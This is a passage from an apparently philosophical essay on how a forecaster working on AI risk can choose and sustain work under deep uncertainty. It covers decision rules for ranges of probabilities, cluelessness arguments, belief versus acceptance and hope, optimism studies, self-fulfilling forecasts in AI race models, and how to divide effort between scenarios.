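She should choose C. This rule would be the same as maximising expected value if her range were a single number, and the same as maximin if it ran from 0% to 100%. Her choice therefore depends heavily on the ends of the range. If she extends hers down to 1% because one pessimistic colleague gave that figure, C's lowest expected value falls to 1.545, and she should choose B.

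The philosopher Isaac Levi proposed a more permissive rule called E-admissibility. It allows any option that has the highest expected value for at least one probability in the range. Each of the forecaster's three options is best at some probability between 5% and 40%, so she may choose any of them. If her range were 10% to 25%, she would have to choose C.

An option can pass this test and still be terrible under other probabilities in the range. *Results* (Aldred and Tremlett, 2026) reports a judge's example from an essay competition about decisions like these. For someone who works at a relatively responsible AI company, staying might be best under one set of probabilities and terrible under another, under which they should leave to campaign for a pause in AI development.

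Some philosophers prefer a looser rule called maximality, which excludes an option only if another one is better at every probability in the range. Suppose option D adds 1.8 points whatever governments do. E-admissibility excludes D because it is not the best option at any probability between 5% and 40%. Maximality allows it because D is better than A and C at 5% and better than B at 40%, so none of them is better than D at every probability in the range. Maxmin expected utility ranks D first because its lowest expected value, 1.8, is the highest of the four.

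Thornley (2026), in *Challenging the unawareness argument with third actions and mixed actions*, argues that maximality should exclude options like D too. If she tosses a coin to choose between B and C, her expected gain is 1.84 points at a probability of 5% and 2.45 at 40%, and the toss beats D at every probability in between. Jesse Clifton, one of the competition's judges, objects that she would have no reason to carry out the plan. Once the toss has selected B, she is comparing B with D again, and neither beats the other throughout the range.

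### Comparing gains or comparing outcomes

So far the forecaster has applied the rules to what each option would add. She could instead apply them to the overall chance that AI goes well. As before, suppose that without her programme this chance is 60% if governments are willing to cooperate and 10% if they aren't. A would change these figures to 70% and 10%, B to 61% and 12%, and C to 66% and 11.5%. Using the overall chance makes no difference to someone who maximises expected value, because at any given probability it adds the same amount to every option, but it makes a large difference to the cautious rules.

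| Rule | Choice when she compares gains | Choice when she compares overall chances |
|---|---|---|
| Maximin | C | B |
| Hurwicz's rule | C up to a weight of 27%, then A | B up to 9%, C up to 27%, then A |
| Minimax regret | A | A |
| Maxmin expected utility, 5% to 40% | C | B |
| E-admissibility, 5% to 40% | A, B or C | A, B or C |

If she is cautious and compares gains, she chooses C, because it is useful whatever governments do and her work won't be wasted. If she is cautious and compares overall chances, she chooses B, because it does the most good if governments refuse, which is the worst case for the world. B is like house insurance, which is a poor investment in most years but pays out when the owner most needs it. Someone who cares more about how AI turns out than about whether her own effort was worthwhile should compare overall chances.

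So not knowing the odds doesn't by itself favour hope or caution. Someone who says "nobody knows, so we may as well aim for the good future" is relying on something like minimax regret, while someone who concludes that we should prepare for the worst is relying on something like maximin. They could agree about every figure in the table, so they would need to argue about the rules. Choosing a rule before seeing what it recommends would help the forecaster avoid picking whichever one supports the job she already wanted.

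### Inconsistent choices over time

Rules that use ranges can lead people to make a series of choices that look foolish together. The philosopher Adam Elga made an influential argument for this in *Subjective Probabilities Should Be Sharp*. To adapt it to the forecaster, suppose she is offered a ticket for 20p that pays £1 if governments cooperate. Its lowest expected value is 5p, so under maxmin expected utility she turns it down. An hour later she is offered a ticket for 70p that pays £1 if governments don't cooperate. Its lowest expected value is 60p, so she turns that down too. Together the two tickets would have cost 90p and paid £1 for certain.

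A person with a single credence can't make this mistake. If her credence in cooperation is above 20% she buys the ticket for cooperation, and if it is below 30% she buys the ticket against it, so she always buys at least one. E-admissibility allows the forecaster to refuse both tickets, though it doesn't require her to.

She would accept both if she saw them side by side, so one reply is that she should think ahead. But even someone who foresees her later choices may lose money. In the earlier example, an official tosses a coin out of sight and reveals only whether it matches the fate of a bill. Whatever he says, the forecaster's credence in heads goes from exactly 50% to a range of 10% to 90%. Before he speaks, she would pay 45p for a ticket that pays £1 on heads, because its expected value is 50p. After he speaks, its lowest expected value is 10p, so she would sell it back for 15p and lose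 30p for certain. She could avoid this by refusing to listen to him, but it seems odd for a rule to make free information worth avoiding.

In *Cluelessness*, DiGiovanni (2026), who relies on ranges of probabilities, replies that such arguments assume a person should consider only the choices still ahead of her. If she may also consider her past choices, she can remember that she paid 45p and refuse to sell for less. This seems reasonable, but she will sometimes have to do something the rule wouldn't recommend if she applied it afresh.

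Something similar could happen in the forecaster's career, though nobody is likely to sell her these tickets. Suppose A achieves nothing until she has worked on it for three years. E-admissibility allows her to start A this year, and if her range stays the same, it may also allow her to leave for B after two years. If she does, she has wasted two years without breaking the rule. She can protect herself by deciding at the start what would justify a change and keeping to that decision.

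### Settling on a number anyway

Bayesians think a rational person has a single probability for every claim and revises it as evidence comes in. Their simpler answer is that the forecaster should settle on a probability by whatever means she can, maximise expected value, and stop worrying. Greaves (2016), in an earlier paper also called *Cluelessness*, presents this as a sceptic's reply. A commenter on *Andreas Mogensen's Maximal Cluelessness* adds that the forecaster's average estimate will surely differ from one question to the next, so she is never completely without an opinion.

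The obvious objection is that the number is arbitrary. Given the same evidence, one person could settle on 5% and choose B, while another settles on 40% and chooses A. A Bayesian has to accept that both may be rational. This is troubling for anyone who thinks evidence ought to settle what people believe, but less so when the decision is about how to spend one's own time.

The forecaster can also check how much she could lose by using a wrong number. If she settles on 20% and chooses C, she loses the most when the true chance is 40%, because C adds 3.3 points and A would have added 4, a loss of 0.7. If she chooses A and the true chance is 5%, she loses 1.45, and if she chooses B and the true chance is 40%, she loses 2.4. Minimax regret therefore favours C when it is applied to her range instead of to the two scenarios. Her number doesn't have to be very accurate if it leads her to an option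 that is close to the best one throughout her range.

### When nobody knows whether an action helps or harms

These rules all assume that the gains in the table are correct. But the forecaster might not know whether working for cooperation would help or harm overall, once she counts all its consequences. Philosophers call this problem cluelessness, and Greaves distinguishes a harmless kind from a troubling one.

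Suppose someone stops to help an old woman across the road. This slightly delays both of them and the people around them. Eventually the delays change which children some couple conceives, and those children go on to affect millions of other lives. These effects probably don't fade, and they don't cancel out. If an action has 10,000 independent effects, each equally likely to do one unit of good or one unit of harm, the total will typically be about 80 units from zero. So nobody can know whether helping the woman will turn out for the best.

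Greaves thinks this shouldn't affect the decision. For every story in which helping her leads to the birth of a dictator, there is an equally plausible story in which walking past does. Their probabilities are equal, so they cancel out in the expected value even though the actual effects don't. This argument relies on the principle of indifference, which failed when the forecaster tried to divide up what governments might do. Greaves argues that it works here because the possibilities come in matching pairs. *The Cluelessness Objection Revisited* rejects her distinction and concludes that the problem is worse than she believes.

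In the cases that trouble Greaves, each side has its own specific arguments, and there is no agreed way to weigh them against each other. Her main example is a charity that gives out bed nets to prevent malaria. The usual calculation counts the young children whose lives the nets save. But saving children also affects the size of the population for generations, and people disagree about whether that is good or bad. These effects could be larger than the benefit to the children. Greaves argues that donors can't rule out harm by assuming that the arguments balance, though she doesn't claim that the nets do harm.

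An international agreement on AI raises similar problems. It might give safety researchers the years they need, but it might also let careless developers catch up or give a few governments lasting control of an extremely powerful technology. These arguments aren't symmetrical, so the forecaster has no reason to treat them as equally strong.

People disagree about whether work on AI risk has already produced a surprise like this. Early warnings about advanced AI might have looked clearly good at the time, but might look worse now if they also encouraged people to build it. *What's the clearest example of a complex cluelessness sign flip* doubts that this is a clear case, and guesses that most people involved already thought their work might do harm.

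Suppose unforeseen effects could add or subtract up to 3 points for each of the forecaster's options. At a 20% chance of cooperation, A is worth from −1 to 5 points, B from −1.2 to 4.8 and C from −0.6 to 5.4. Since every range includes zero, she can't tell whether any of them is better than doing nothing. Under maxmin expected utility she should do nothing, because that is certain to add zero, while the worst case for each option is negative.

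But doing nothing looks safe only because she measures everything from it. If she started from B instead, doing nothing would be worth between −4.8 and 1.2 points, and by the same rule she should choose B. *The Learning Trap* makes the related point that if she can't compare an action with the status quo, the status quo isn't better. In its simulation, agents that picked at random among the options they couldn't rule out learned from the results, and narrowed eleven options to fewer than two on average after 100 steps. Agents that stuck to the default learned nothing. The forecaster can't run AI development 100 times, but she can learn from small projects, such as a trial of an inspection method.

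### Mogensen, DiGiovanni and the replies

The philosopher Andreas Mogensen argues in *Maximal Cluelessness* that this problem threatens many of the recommendations made by effective altruists, who try to do as much good as possible with their time and money. If they care about the distant future, admit how little they know about it, and use the maximality rule, they may have no grounds for many of their usual priorities.

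DiGiovanni (2025) goes further in *Why impartial altruists should suspend judgment under unawareness*, by considering possibilities we don't fully grasp. Unawareness means not having thought of some possibilities, or having only a vague idea of what they involve, whereas ordinary uncertainty means not knowing which of several possibilities will happen. The stallholder knows that Saturday will bring sun or rain, but the forecaster, who has divided the future into two scenarios, may have left out the one that matters most.

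DiGiovanni argues that to prefer one action to another on impartial grounds, a person needs reason to think that an ideal reasoner with her evidence would expect the first to have better total consequences, for everyone and for all time. If her understanding of those consequences is too coarse, she can't say which action such a reasoner would prefer. DiGiovanni thinks everyone's understanding is that coarse, so nobody has an impartial reason to prefer any action to any other. People could still have other reasons to act, such as honesty or compassion.

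One reply is that the possibilities nobody has thought of should cancel out on average, since they could be good or bad. DiGiovanni answers that not knowing the direction of an effect doesn't make both directions equally likely. Another reply is that a person should follow her judgement because it is probably at least slightly better than chance. This would be enough if it were true, but nobody has checked, or could check, predictions about the total effects of an action against the results.

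A different worry is that the argument would also apply to everyday decisions. Greaves notes that people face conflicting arguments with no agreed way to weigh them when they choose a degree or decide whether to have children. Most people accept that they have to use their judgement, and we would think something was wrong with a person who couldn't decide anything. DiGiovanni replies that people understand everyday decisions much better and can learn from how similar ones turned out. *The Train to Arbitraryland* suggests testing where this difference begins by starting with a button that would certainly cause a catastrophe, which nobody should press, and adding complications one at a time to see when the judgement against pressing it becomes arbitrary.

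*Unawareness as a computational constraint* attributes the problem to limited thinking time. When a new argument changes someone's mind, she often already had the relevant facts but hadn't put them together. On this view, her current estimate is an unfinished calculation, and she can act on it while she keeps working. This describes many surprises well, but some depend on facts that nobody has yet.

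In his competition essay, Magnus Vinding objects that maximality is too abrupt. If one option is better than another at every probability in a range, adding a single probability at which it is worse makes the two impossible to compare. He proposes degrees of preference instead. In one version, each option has a range of expected values, and the score is the difference between the two ranges' midpoints divided by half the ranges' combined width. A score of 1 or more means that the ranges don't overlap.

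With her original range and gains, the forecaster's expected values run from 0.5 to 4 for A, from 1.6 to 1.95 for B and from 1.725 to 3.3 for C. C beats B with a score of 0.77 and beats A with a score of 0.10, so she should lean strongly towards C over B and only slightly towards C over A. This gives her more guidance than maximality does, but it still relies partly on a precise probability, because the midpoints of the expected-value ranges in a table like hers are the expected values at 22.5%, the middle of her probability range. Aldred and Tremlett also report that one of the judges thinks the boundaries of such ranges are too fuzzy in practice for anyone to say even how strongly one action is preferable to another.

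The simplest reply is to ignore the problem. If the argument is right, no action is better than any other on impartial grounds, so the forecaster loses nothing by assuming that it is wrong. A commenter on DiGiovanni's *Cluelessness* defends this view at length, and *A case for ignoring unawareness* develops it. Similarly, a planner loses nothing by assuming that it isn't too late to avoid disaster if every route to success depends on that being true.

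DiGiovanni answers that she might lose something, because her other reasons for acting would still matter. If she had to mislead people to get an agreement signed, her duty to be honest would be a reason not to, and an uncertain chance of improving the distant future might not outweigh it. But if A, B and C are all honest work, she loses very little by ignoring the problem.

The competition drew 76 essays in August 2026. Its three judges, who included DiGiovanni and Mogensen, wrote that none of the essays had significantly changed their minds. Since two of the judges had helped develop the arguments being criticized, this isn't strong evidence that the replies fail.

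The argument is also strongest against someone who counts every consequence for everyone who will ever live. If the forecaster mainly wants AI not to kill or disempower people alive today and their children, she has far fewer consequences to compare. She may still be wrong about whether an agreement would leave careless companies in the lead, but that depends largely on what happens in the next ten or twenty years. She can also look for evidence in how companies and governments responded to earlier agreements on dangerous technologies.

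## Aiming for an outcome without believing it will happen

After choosing an option, the forecaster has to carry it out, perhaps for many years. Under options A and C, she will spend much of that time working on an international agreement that she thinks governments will probably never want. She has to recruit diplomats and draft inspection rules as if someone will use them, and still say "20%" when a journalist asks how likely an agreement is.

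People often aim for an outcome in small matters without believing it will happen, even though this can look dishonest or impossible to keep up. A goalkeeper knows that about three in four penalties go in, and he still dives as hard as he can without believing he will save this one. The forecaster's case is harder mainly because she has to keep working through years of bad news, while a penalty is over in a second.

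### Believing a claim and accepting it

Philosophers use a distinction between belief and acceptance to describe what she is doing. Alston's *Belief, Acceptance, and Religious Faith* takes it largely from L. Jonathan Cohen. For Cohen, believing something means being disposed to feel that it is true when you think about it. Accepting something means having a policy of using it as a premise when you decide what to do or think in some context, whether or not it feels true.

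People can't choose their beliefs directly. Alston says that if he tried to make himself believe that Salem is the capital of Massachusetts, he wouldn't know what button to push. But people can choose what to accept, and they can accept something in one setting but not another. Soter, in *Acceptance and the Ethics of Belief*, gives the example of a lawyer who thinks her client is guilty. She accepts that he is innocent while she argues his case in court, but not at brunch with her friends. It would be very odd for a belief to change with the setting in this way, such as believing only on Tuesdays that Mercury is the planet closest to the sun.

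Bratman (1992) argues in *Practical reasoning and acceptance in a context* that practical pressures can make such acceptance reasonable, and that accepting something is more than supposing or pretending it is true. While drafting inspection rules, the forecaster can accept that governments will want an agreement, because the rules are useless otherwise and she would never finish them if she reconsidered the point at every paragraph. When she divides her budget between cooperation and other work, she goes back to her 20% estimate.

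A person can't accept just anything as a premise. Alston imagines a defensive captain in American football who isn't sure what the other team will do but has to line up his players somehow, so he accepts that they will run up the middle because that seems the most likely play. He couldn't accept that the quarterback will run in the wrong direction. *Believing, Accepting, and Holding True* argues that acceptance always rests on belief and is a kind of belief. If so, someone who thinks cooperation is impossible can't accept it as a premise, but someone who gives it a 20% chance probably can. Alston also treats a working assumption as weaker than acceptance, and the forecaster may need only a working assumption.

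Acceptance carries a risk for planners because it doesn't come in degrees. A person can be 20% confident of something, but a plan either includes it as a premise or doesn't. If the forecaster accepts cooperation, reliable inspections and compliance by companies as premises, the 3.2% chance of getting all three appears nowhere in the plan. The premises all look equally certain, which may be one reason people lose count of their assumptions.

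### Hope as a way to keep going

Pettit (2004), in *Hope and Its Place in Mind*, explains hope as something close to acceptance. In a thin sense, a person hopes for anything she wants and considers possible but not certain, such as apple pie for dinner. Pettit focuses on a stronger kind, in which a person acts as if the thing will happen, or has a good chance of happening, to avoid losing heart.

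He compares this to precaution. When a homeowner and a builder agree on a price of $100,000, the usual advice is for the homeowner to plan everything else, such as the furnishings, as if the work will cost $110,000. She can still believe it will cost $100,000. Planning around the higher figure protects her from overspending and from having to change her plans whenever the price of materials changes.

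Hope helps people who are prone to despair. Many people find a 10% chance of success so depressing that they hardly try, which pushes their real chance below 10%. Someone who acts as if success is likely tries hard enough to have the full 10% chance.

Unlike hope, the homeowner's caution would make sense even for someone without emotions, because running out of money halfway through is worse than having some left over. Hope helps only people whose spirits affect their work, and Pettit says that a being like Mr Spock from *Star Trek* could do without it. If the forecaster works as well at 20% as she would at 60%, she doesn't need it either. Moellendorf argues in *Hope and Reasons* that hope is permissible only when there are adequate reasons for it, and that it may be good but isn't required.

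If low spirits do affect her work, the running table gives some idea of how much hope matters. At a 20% chance of cooperation, C adds 2.4 points and A adds 2, so she loses 0.4 points if she picks A because she is acting as if cooperation is likely. But if a discouraged staff would achieve less than five-sixths of what C could add, she would do better to pick A with a hopeful staff. She does best if she chooses C based on the odds she actually believes and then works on it hopefully.

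She could also change her goal. *MIRI's "Death with Dignity" in 60 seconds*, a summary of the Yudkowsky post that Ladish was answering, says that people who would otherwise give up can change their psychology (which is very hard), their beliefs, or their goals. Yudkowsky changes his goal by aiming for better log odds. The summary compares him to soldiers who face awful odds in battle and decide to fight to their last breath instead of expecting a miracle.

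Ladish finds Yudkowsky's version depressing and prefers to keep hoping while admitting the odds are grim. He says that thinking about a glorious future helps him get up in the morning, but he isn't sure how many people are like him, so the choice between the two approaches may depend on temperament.

### How a premise gets into a forecast

The summary's objection to changing beliefs is that beliefs are connected. Someone who forces herself to believe that survival is likely will draw conclusions from that belief, leading her to make silly decisions and poor predictions about AI. Acceptance is supposed to avoid this, but it can do so only if something keeps the premise out of her forecasts.

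Soter suggests a mechanism called cognitive gating, in which a person who accepts a claim keeps her contrary belief but stops it from having its usual effects on how she reasons and acts. Soter argues that people do this with the same mental processes they use to control their emotional reactions, as a shop assistant might when a customer is rude. On this account, the forecaster keeps her 20% estimate while she drafts her rules, and she can rely on it again when she stops.

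This makes it plausible that she can keep the two apart for an afternoon. Doing so for ten years is harder, because over that time her forecast needs new evidence. Pettit says that a hopeful person may refuse to listen to reasons for doubt, since she knows that her hope is fragile. He denies that this is self-deception, because she is open about what she is doing. But if she refuses often enough, she will base her forecast on whatever her supporters chose to tell her, and she won't know what she missed. That may be worth accepting for a patient who wants to get through an illness, but it is a much more serious problem for someone whose forecast other people rely on.

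If the forecaster's draft says that inspectors will need training by 2029, a colleague who reads it a year later may also mistake this premise for a prediction. People who repeat a hopeful claim in public, among colleagues who do the same, may come to believe it without any new evidence.

### Believing more than the evidence supports

Some philosophers think it can be acceptable to hold a belief that goes beyond the evidence. They are usually arguing with W. K. Clifford. In 1877, he described a shipowner who talks himself out of his doubts about an old ship and sends it to sea full of emigrants. Clifford thought the owner was guilty even if the ship arrived safely, because the owner had no right to believe it was safe.

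William James replied in *The Will to Believe* (1896) that this rule is too strict when evidence can't settle a question and the choice is important and unavoidable. His most persuasive examples are beliefs that help make themselves true. In an earlier essay, he imagined a climber who can get off a mountain only by making a terrible leap. The climber will succeed if he is confident, but will fall if he hesitates.

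Suppose the climber's chance of success is 20% plus half the chance he believes he has. If he believes it is 40%, his chance is 20% + 20% = 40%, so his belief is accurate. If he can get himself to believe it is 90%, he will be overconfident but much more likely to live, because his chance rises to 65%.

An evidentialist, who thinks beliefs should follow the evidence alone, can agree that overconfidence would be useful here and still deny that the evidence supports 90%. Another reply is that the climber doesn't need the belief as long as he jumps the way a confident person would. Soter favours this approach for similar cases, such as an athlete who might run better if she believed she would beat the odds. On this view, she has reason to accept, rather than believe, that she will win.

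If only real belief will steady the climber's legs, James seems right that the climber is better off believing. But the forecaster's private opinion can hardly change what governments do, and she uses the same estimate for many other decisions, which a false belief would make worse.

The philosophers Jennifer Morton and Sarah Paul defend a more modest view in their 2019 paper on grit, the capacity to persevere with a difficult long-term goal. They point out that reasonable people differ in how much evidence they need before they change their minds. They argue that someone committed to a hard goal may need more evidence than a detached observer before she concludes that she will fail.

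Suppose a round of talks between governments collapses, and that a collapse is twice as likely if they are unwilling to cooperate. A detached observer who began at 20% should fall to 11%, and to 6% after a second collapse. If the forecaster has grit, she might stay near 20% for longer. An evidentialist would tell her to be patient with the plan instead of the forecast. She can lower her forecast to 11% immediately and carry on with C, which is still the best option while her forecast is above 9%. She should change to B after the second collapse, but she won't see this if her forecast is still 20%.

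### Whether optimism improves performance

Many people think optimism helps once the decision is made. Tenney, Logg and Moore (2015), in *(Too) Optimistic About Optimism*, asked 80 people what someone in a story should believe about her chances, for example after investing in a new business. When she needed motivation to work hard, they recommended on average that she overestimate her chances by 8 percentage points. When she had to make important decisions based on her chances, their recommendation did not differ significantly from the truth.

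Tenney and colleagues then tested whether optimism improves results. They gave participants a practice test and told them, at random, to expect either a good or a bad result on the real one. Other participants predicted how the two groups would do.

| Task | Test-takers | Actual results, optimists and pessimists | Predicted results, optimists and pessimists |
|---|---|---|---|
| Guessing ages from photographs | 102 | 42.7% and 39.4% | 60.7% and 46.5% |
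| Maths test, online | 203 | 45.3% and 44.0% | 67.3% and 54.9% |
| Maths test, in person | 109 | 54.4% and 54.0% | 75.6% and 46.7% |
| Finding a cartoon character in 12 crowded pictures | 310 | 5.57 and 5.29 found | 8.14 and 6.08 found |

None of the differences in actual results was statistically significant. The pessimists did better in another online maths experiment (45.0% against 38.4%), but the gap was no longer significant once the researchers controlled for practice scores.

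These experiments don't rule out an effect of optimism. In the age-guessing test, the data are consistent with anything from a loss of about 2 points to a gain of about 9, though the predictors expected a gain of 14. Optimism did make people more persistent. In the picture search, the optimists kept looking about a fifth longer than the pessimists (15.0 minutes versus 12.4) and found about 5% more.

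Encouragement may even make some people perform worse. In 1986, the psychologists Julie Norem and Nancy Cantor published research on "defensive pessimists", who usually do well but prepare for a test by expecting to do badly and thinking through what could go wrong. These people did worse when the researchers disrupted this strategy by encouraging them to expect success.

The psychologist Gabriele Oettingen distinguishes between expecting success and daydreaming about it. In a study published in 1991, she and Thomas Wadden followed 25 obese women through a year-long weight-loss programme. Women who expected to reach their goal lost more weight, but those with rosier fantasies about it lost less. Oettingen later developed mental contrasting, in which a person imagines reaching a goal and then the main obstacle to it.

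In her studies, mental contrasting strengthened people's commitment if they expected to succeed and weakened it if they didn't. So it may be the wrong technique for someone who wants to keep going with a one-in-five chance of success, unless they apply it to a nearer goal they will probably reach, such as a working inspection method. In 2021 Wang, Wang and Gai pooled 21 studies of mental contrasting combined with specific plans for dealing with obstacles. On average, the combination improved progress towards goals by about a third of a standard deviation, a small to moderate effect. The true figure may be lower, because studies that find no effect are harder to publish.

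It is hard to know how much of this applies to work that lasts for years. Most participants in the experiments by Tenney and colleagues were online workers who earned less than a dollar for a short task, and their scores depended heavily on skill. In a ten-year project people often fail because they stop, so persisting a fifth longer could help far more than it did in the picture search. It could also do more harm, if the forecaster spends two extra years on something she should have left.

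The experiments also changed what people expected of themselves, whereas the forecaster's doubts are mostly about governments. They created optimism by giving people false feedback, which she can't give herself.

### Forecasts that change what they forecast

James also gave an example in which the outcome depends on many people's beliefs. A few robbers can loot a train full of brave passengers, because each passenger expects to be shot before anyone backs him up. If each passenger believed the others would resist with him, they would all resist, and nobody would try to rob trains.

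Two governments deciding whether to hold back on AI could be in a similar position. Suppose each gets 4 if both hold back, 0 if it holds back and the other races, and 2 if it races, whatever the other does. If a government thinks the other has a chance *q* of holding back, then holding back gets it 4*q* on average, which is more than 2 only if *q* is above 50%. Two governments that each give the other a 60% chance of holding back will therefore both hold back and get 4, while two that each give the other a 40% chance will both race and get 2, even though both pairs have the same interests.

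A public forecast could determine which of these happens. Suppose each government thinks there is a 55% chance that the other will hold back, then moves its estimate halfway towards the figure a respected forecaster publishes. If she publishes a figure above 45%, they both hold back. If she publishes 30%, both estimates fall to 42.5% and the governments race, which will make her forecast look accurate even though it helped to cause the race.

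If she is tempted into publishing 60% when she believes 30%, she could harm a government that trusts her. Suppose the other government really has only a 30% chance of holding back. Restraint is then worth 1.2 to the government that believed her, whereas racing would have been worth 2. That government is unlikely to trust her again. Too much optimism can also breed complacency, since governments that think cooperation is assured may not bother to build the inspections it depends on.

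She could do more good by changing the payoffs. If inspections revealed cheating early enough for a government to respond, restraint might be worth 1 instead of 0 when the other side races. Its expected value would then be 4*q* + (1 − *q*) = 1 + 3*q*, which is more than 2 when *q* is above a third. Two governments that each see a 40% chance of the other holding back would now hold back themselves, without anyone having to exaggerate.

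Pettit thinks groups often deal with mutual doubt through a kind of ceremony, in which everyone openly commits to acting as if the others will do their part. The group falls apart when its members go back to their private doubts. Rival governments would want more than a ceremony, but a step that requires some sacrifice, such as opening a laboratory to inspectors, could give each of them evidence about the other.

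It isn't clear that AI has this structure. Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026), in *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, model two states that can race to build superintelligence, meaning AI that greatly exceeds humans at almost all economically relevant mental work, or pause. Racing makes a state more likely to win, but if a racing state wins there is a 15% chance of a disaster that ruins both. They find four possible situations:

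- **Trust:** both states prefer a joint pause to a joint race, but each fears pausing alone, as in the game above.
- **Preemption:** racing is the only stable outcome, so trust makes no difference.
- **Safe Harmony:** disaster would be so costly that both states pause.
- **Subversion:** the leading state pauses and the one behind races to overtake it.

In the paper's formulas, whether a state should pause depends heavily on how bad a disaster would be. Two evenly matched states in a winner-takes-all contest are in the Trust situation if a disaster would be between about 0.8 and 2.2 times as bad as a safe win would be good. If the disaster would be exactly as bad as the win would be good, each state should pause only if it thinks the other is at least 70% likely to pause. That threshold falls to 30% if the disaster would be 1.5 times as bad. These figures assume a technological uncertainty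 of 0.2, the higher of the two values in the paper's charts.

So public pessimism encourages racing if people are pessimistic about a rival's intentions, but restraint if they are pessimistic about what uncontrolled AI would do. A forecaster who says only that AI will probably go badly could have either effect.

The model is highly simplified. Its two states choose only once, and it treats the harm from a disaster as a fact, leaving each side's beliefs about that harm to future work. The paper is a preprint, and two of its seven authors are affiliated with the Future of Life Institute, which has called for a ban on developing superintelligence.

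Some forecasts are about the forecaster's own actions. Professor Procrastinate, a familiar character in philosophy, predicts that he won't write a review he has good reason to write, because he always puts things off. In *Prediction and Decision*, Hieronymi (2026) challenges the idea that predicting and deciding are isolated from each other. Governments can confuse predicting with deciding as easily as the professor does. A minister who predicts that her country will never hold back on AI may be describing a choice that she and her colleagues have yet to make.

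### Keeping the forecast and the plan apart

The forecaster can start by writing her forecast and her plan in separate documents. The forecast gives a probability, a date and her reasons, and she writes it before she decides what to do. The plan lists every premise it relies on, with her probability for each one and for all of them together. A colleague who reads in the plan that inspectors will need training by 2029 can then see that this depends on a premise the forecaster gives a 20% chance.

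She can also decide when to look at the odds, perhaps updating her forecast every three months and otherwise getting on with the work. She doesn't need to reconsider a ten-year programme every morning, and trying to would leave her reacting to the news. At each update she should hear the evidence she would rather avoid, preferably from someone whose job doesn't depend on the agreement. If funders or journalists ask what she expects, she should give them the forecast and then explain why the work is worth doing at those odds.

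She can occasionally compare her team's forecasts with those of outsiders. Suppose both groups start at 20%, and two years later her team says 45% while the outsiders still say 20%. Her team may have learned something in private talks with diplomats. If they can't point to anything they learned, their forecast has probably risen because they are committed to the plan.

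## Dividing effort between scenarios and knowing when to change course

Options A, B and C are fixed programmes, but the forecaster can split a real budget in any proportion between working for cooperation and preparing for its absence, and can change the split as news comes in.

Whether she should split her effort depends on how much each extra bit of it achieves. If twice the effort always achieved twice as much, she should put everything into whichever kind of work had the higher expected value. In most work, though, each extra bit of effort achieves less than the last. The first diplomat she hires will meet the officials who matter most, and the twentieth will mostly meet people who have already heard the argument. This is why C in the running table, with half its staff on cooperation, adds 6 of A's 10 points instead of 5.

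### The best split

A simple way to model diminishing returns is to let results rise with the square root of effort, so that a quarter of the effort achieves half the result. Suppose full effort on cooperation adds 10 points if governments are willing, and full effort on preparation adds 2 points if they aren't. (This leaves out the 1 point that B adds when governments are willing, to keep the algebra short.) If *s* is the share of effort that goes to cooperation and *p* is her credence that governments are willing, the expected gain is:

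10*p*√*s* + 2(1 − *p*)√(1 − *s*)

At the best split, a little extra effort must add the same amount on either side, since otherwise she could do better by moving some across. Extra effort on cooperation adds at a rate of 10*p* / 2√*s*, and extra effort on preparation adds at a rate of 2(1 − *p*) / 2√(1 − *s*). Setting these equal, rearranging and squaring gives the best ratio of effort:

*s* / (1 − *s*) = (10*p* / 2(1 − *p*))²

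The fraction in brackets compares what the two kinds of work would be worth at full effort. If one is worth twice as much as the other, it should get four times as much effort rather than all of it.

| Credence that governments are willing | Share of effort for cooperation | Gain from the best split | Gain from the better single programme |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 6% | 1.96 | 1.90 |
| 10% | 24% | 2.06 | 1.80 |
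| 20% | 61% | 2.56 | 2.00 |
| 40% | 92% | 4.18 | 4.00 |

At 20%, most of the effort goes to a scenario that she thinks probably won't happen. But the exact split makes little difference to her score. If the true chance is 20% and she divides her effort equally, she gets 2.55 points instead of 2.56. If she uses the best split for a 10% or 40% chance, she gets about 2.4. So splitting her effort avoids much of the loss that a wrong probability would otherwise cause.

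The square root is a guess about how returns diminish. If results rose with the cube root of effort, the best share for cooperation, at a probability of 20%, would be 58%. If returns barely diminished (effort to the power of 0.9), it would be 90%. Including the omitted 1 point for B lowers the square-root figure from 61% to 55%. With more than two scenarios, the square-root assumption implies that each should get effort in proportion to the square of the product of its probability and gain, if work aimed at one scenario achieves nothing in the others.

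### When splitting is a mistake

The formula assumes that even a small amount of effort achieves something. But a programme may need negotiators in several capitals, lawyers and technical staff before any government takes it seriously. Suppose work on cooperation achieves nothing unless it gets at least 80% of her budget. At a credence of 10%, the formula gives cooperation 24%, which would achieve nothing, and the rest of her work would add 1.57 points. She would get 1.70 points by giving cooperation 80%, and 1.80 by dropping it.

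The formula also assumes that the two kinds of work don't interfere with each other. Preparing for a world without an agreement might look to a rival government like preparing to race, and campaigning for an agreement might annoy the companies whose help the preparations need. At a credence of 20%, she would do better to choose A alone if doing both reduces the gains from each by more than about 22%.

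### One person's effort and a community's

The formula divides the total effort, but that doesn't mean each person should divide her own week the same way. Someone who spends three days a week learning diplomacy and two learning to secure data centres may become good at neither. A community of 1,000 people can instead have 610 specialise in cooperation and 390 in preparation.

The forecaster should therefore ask what one more person would add, given what everyone else is doing. If 900 of the 1,000 already work on cooperation, the next person would add about 2.4 times as much by working on preparation as by joining them, even though cooperation should get more people overall. So someone's job may not show which scenario she thinks is more likely, or even which she thinks deserves more effort.

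Disagreement can help a community divide its effort. Suppose half the community puts the chance of cooperation at 10% and the other half at 40%, and each person works full time on the programme their own estimate favours. The community splits evenly, which is close to ideal if the true chance is 20%. If everyone agreed on 20% and chose the better single programme, they would all work on cooperation and achieve less.

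But people also follow fashion and funding, so a community can't rely on dividing its effort well by accident. *We need breadth-first AI safety plans* recommends starting with the main branches of the future, because they cover the most probability. It praises a report by Peter Barnett and Aaron Scher that takes four possible futures and considers how each could end well. A single organisation can do some of this too. Google's plan, for example, includes work to stop an AI model from pursuing the wrong goals, and separate work to limit the damage if it does.

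### Robust decision making, step by step

The forecaster can divide her effort by formula only if she has a probability for each scenario. Planners who use robust decision making, which Robert Lempert and colleagues at RAND set out in *Shaping the Next One Hundred Years* (2003), start instead with the options and look for the scenarios where each one fails. Mengesha, Collins and colleagues note in *Capability-Based Planning for AI Crisis Preparedness* (2026) that governments already use related methods in defence planning, financial supervision and flood protection.

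The forecaster first lists the options, then tests them in many possible futures. Analysts usually do this with a computer model and hundreds or thousands of futures, but this example uses four, which differ in whether governments are willing to cooperate and whether very powerful AI arrives soon or late. Unlike survival-weighted planning, this method keeps the futures the planner wouldn't live to see. The forecaster also sets a standard, in this case that an option should add more than 1 point in every future.

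| Future | A | B | C | C, amended |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Governments willing, AI late | 10 | 1 | 6 | 5.5 |
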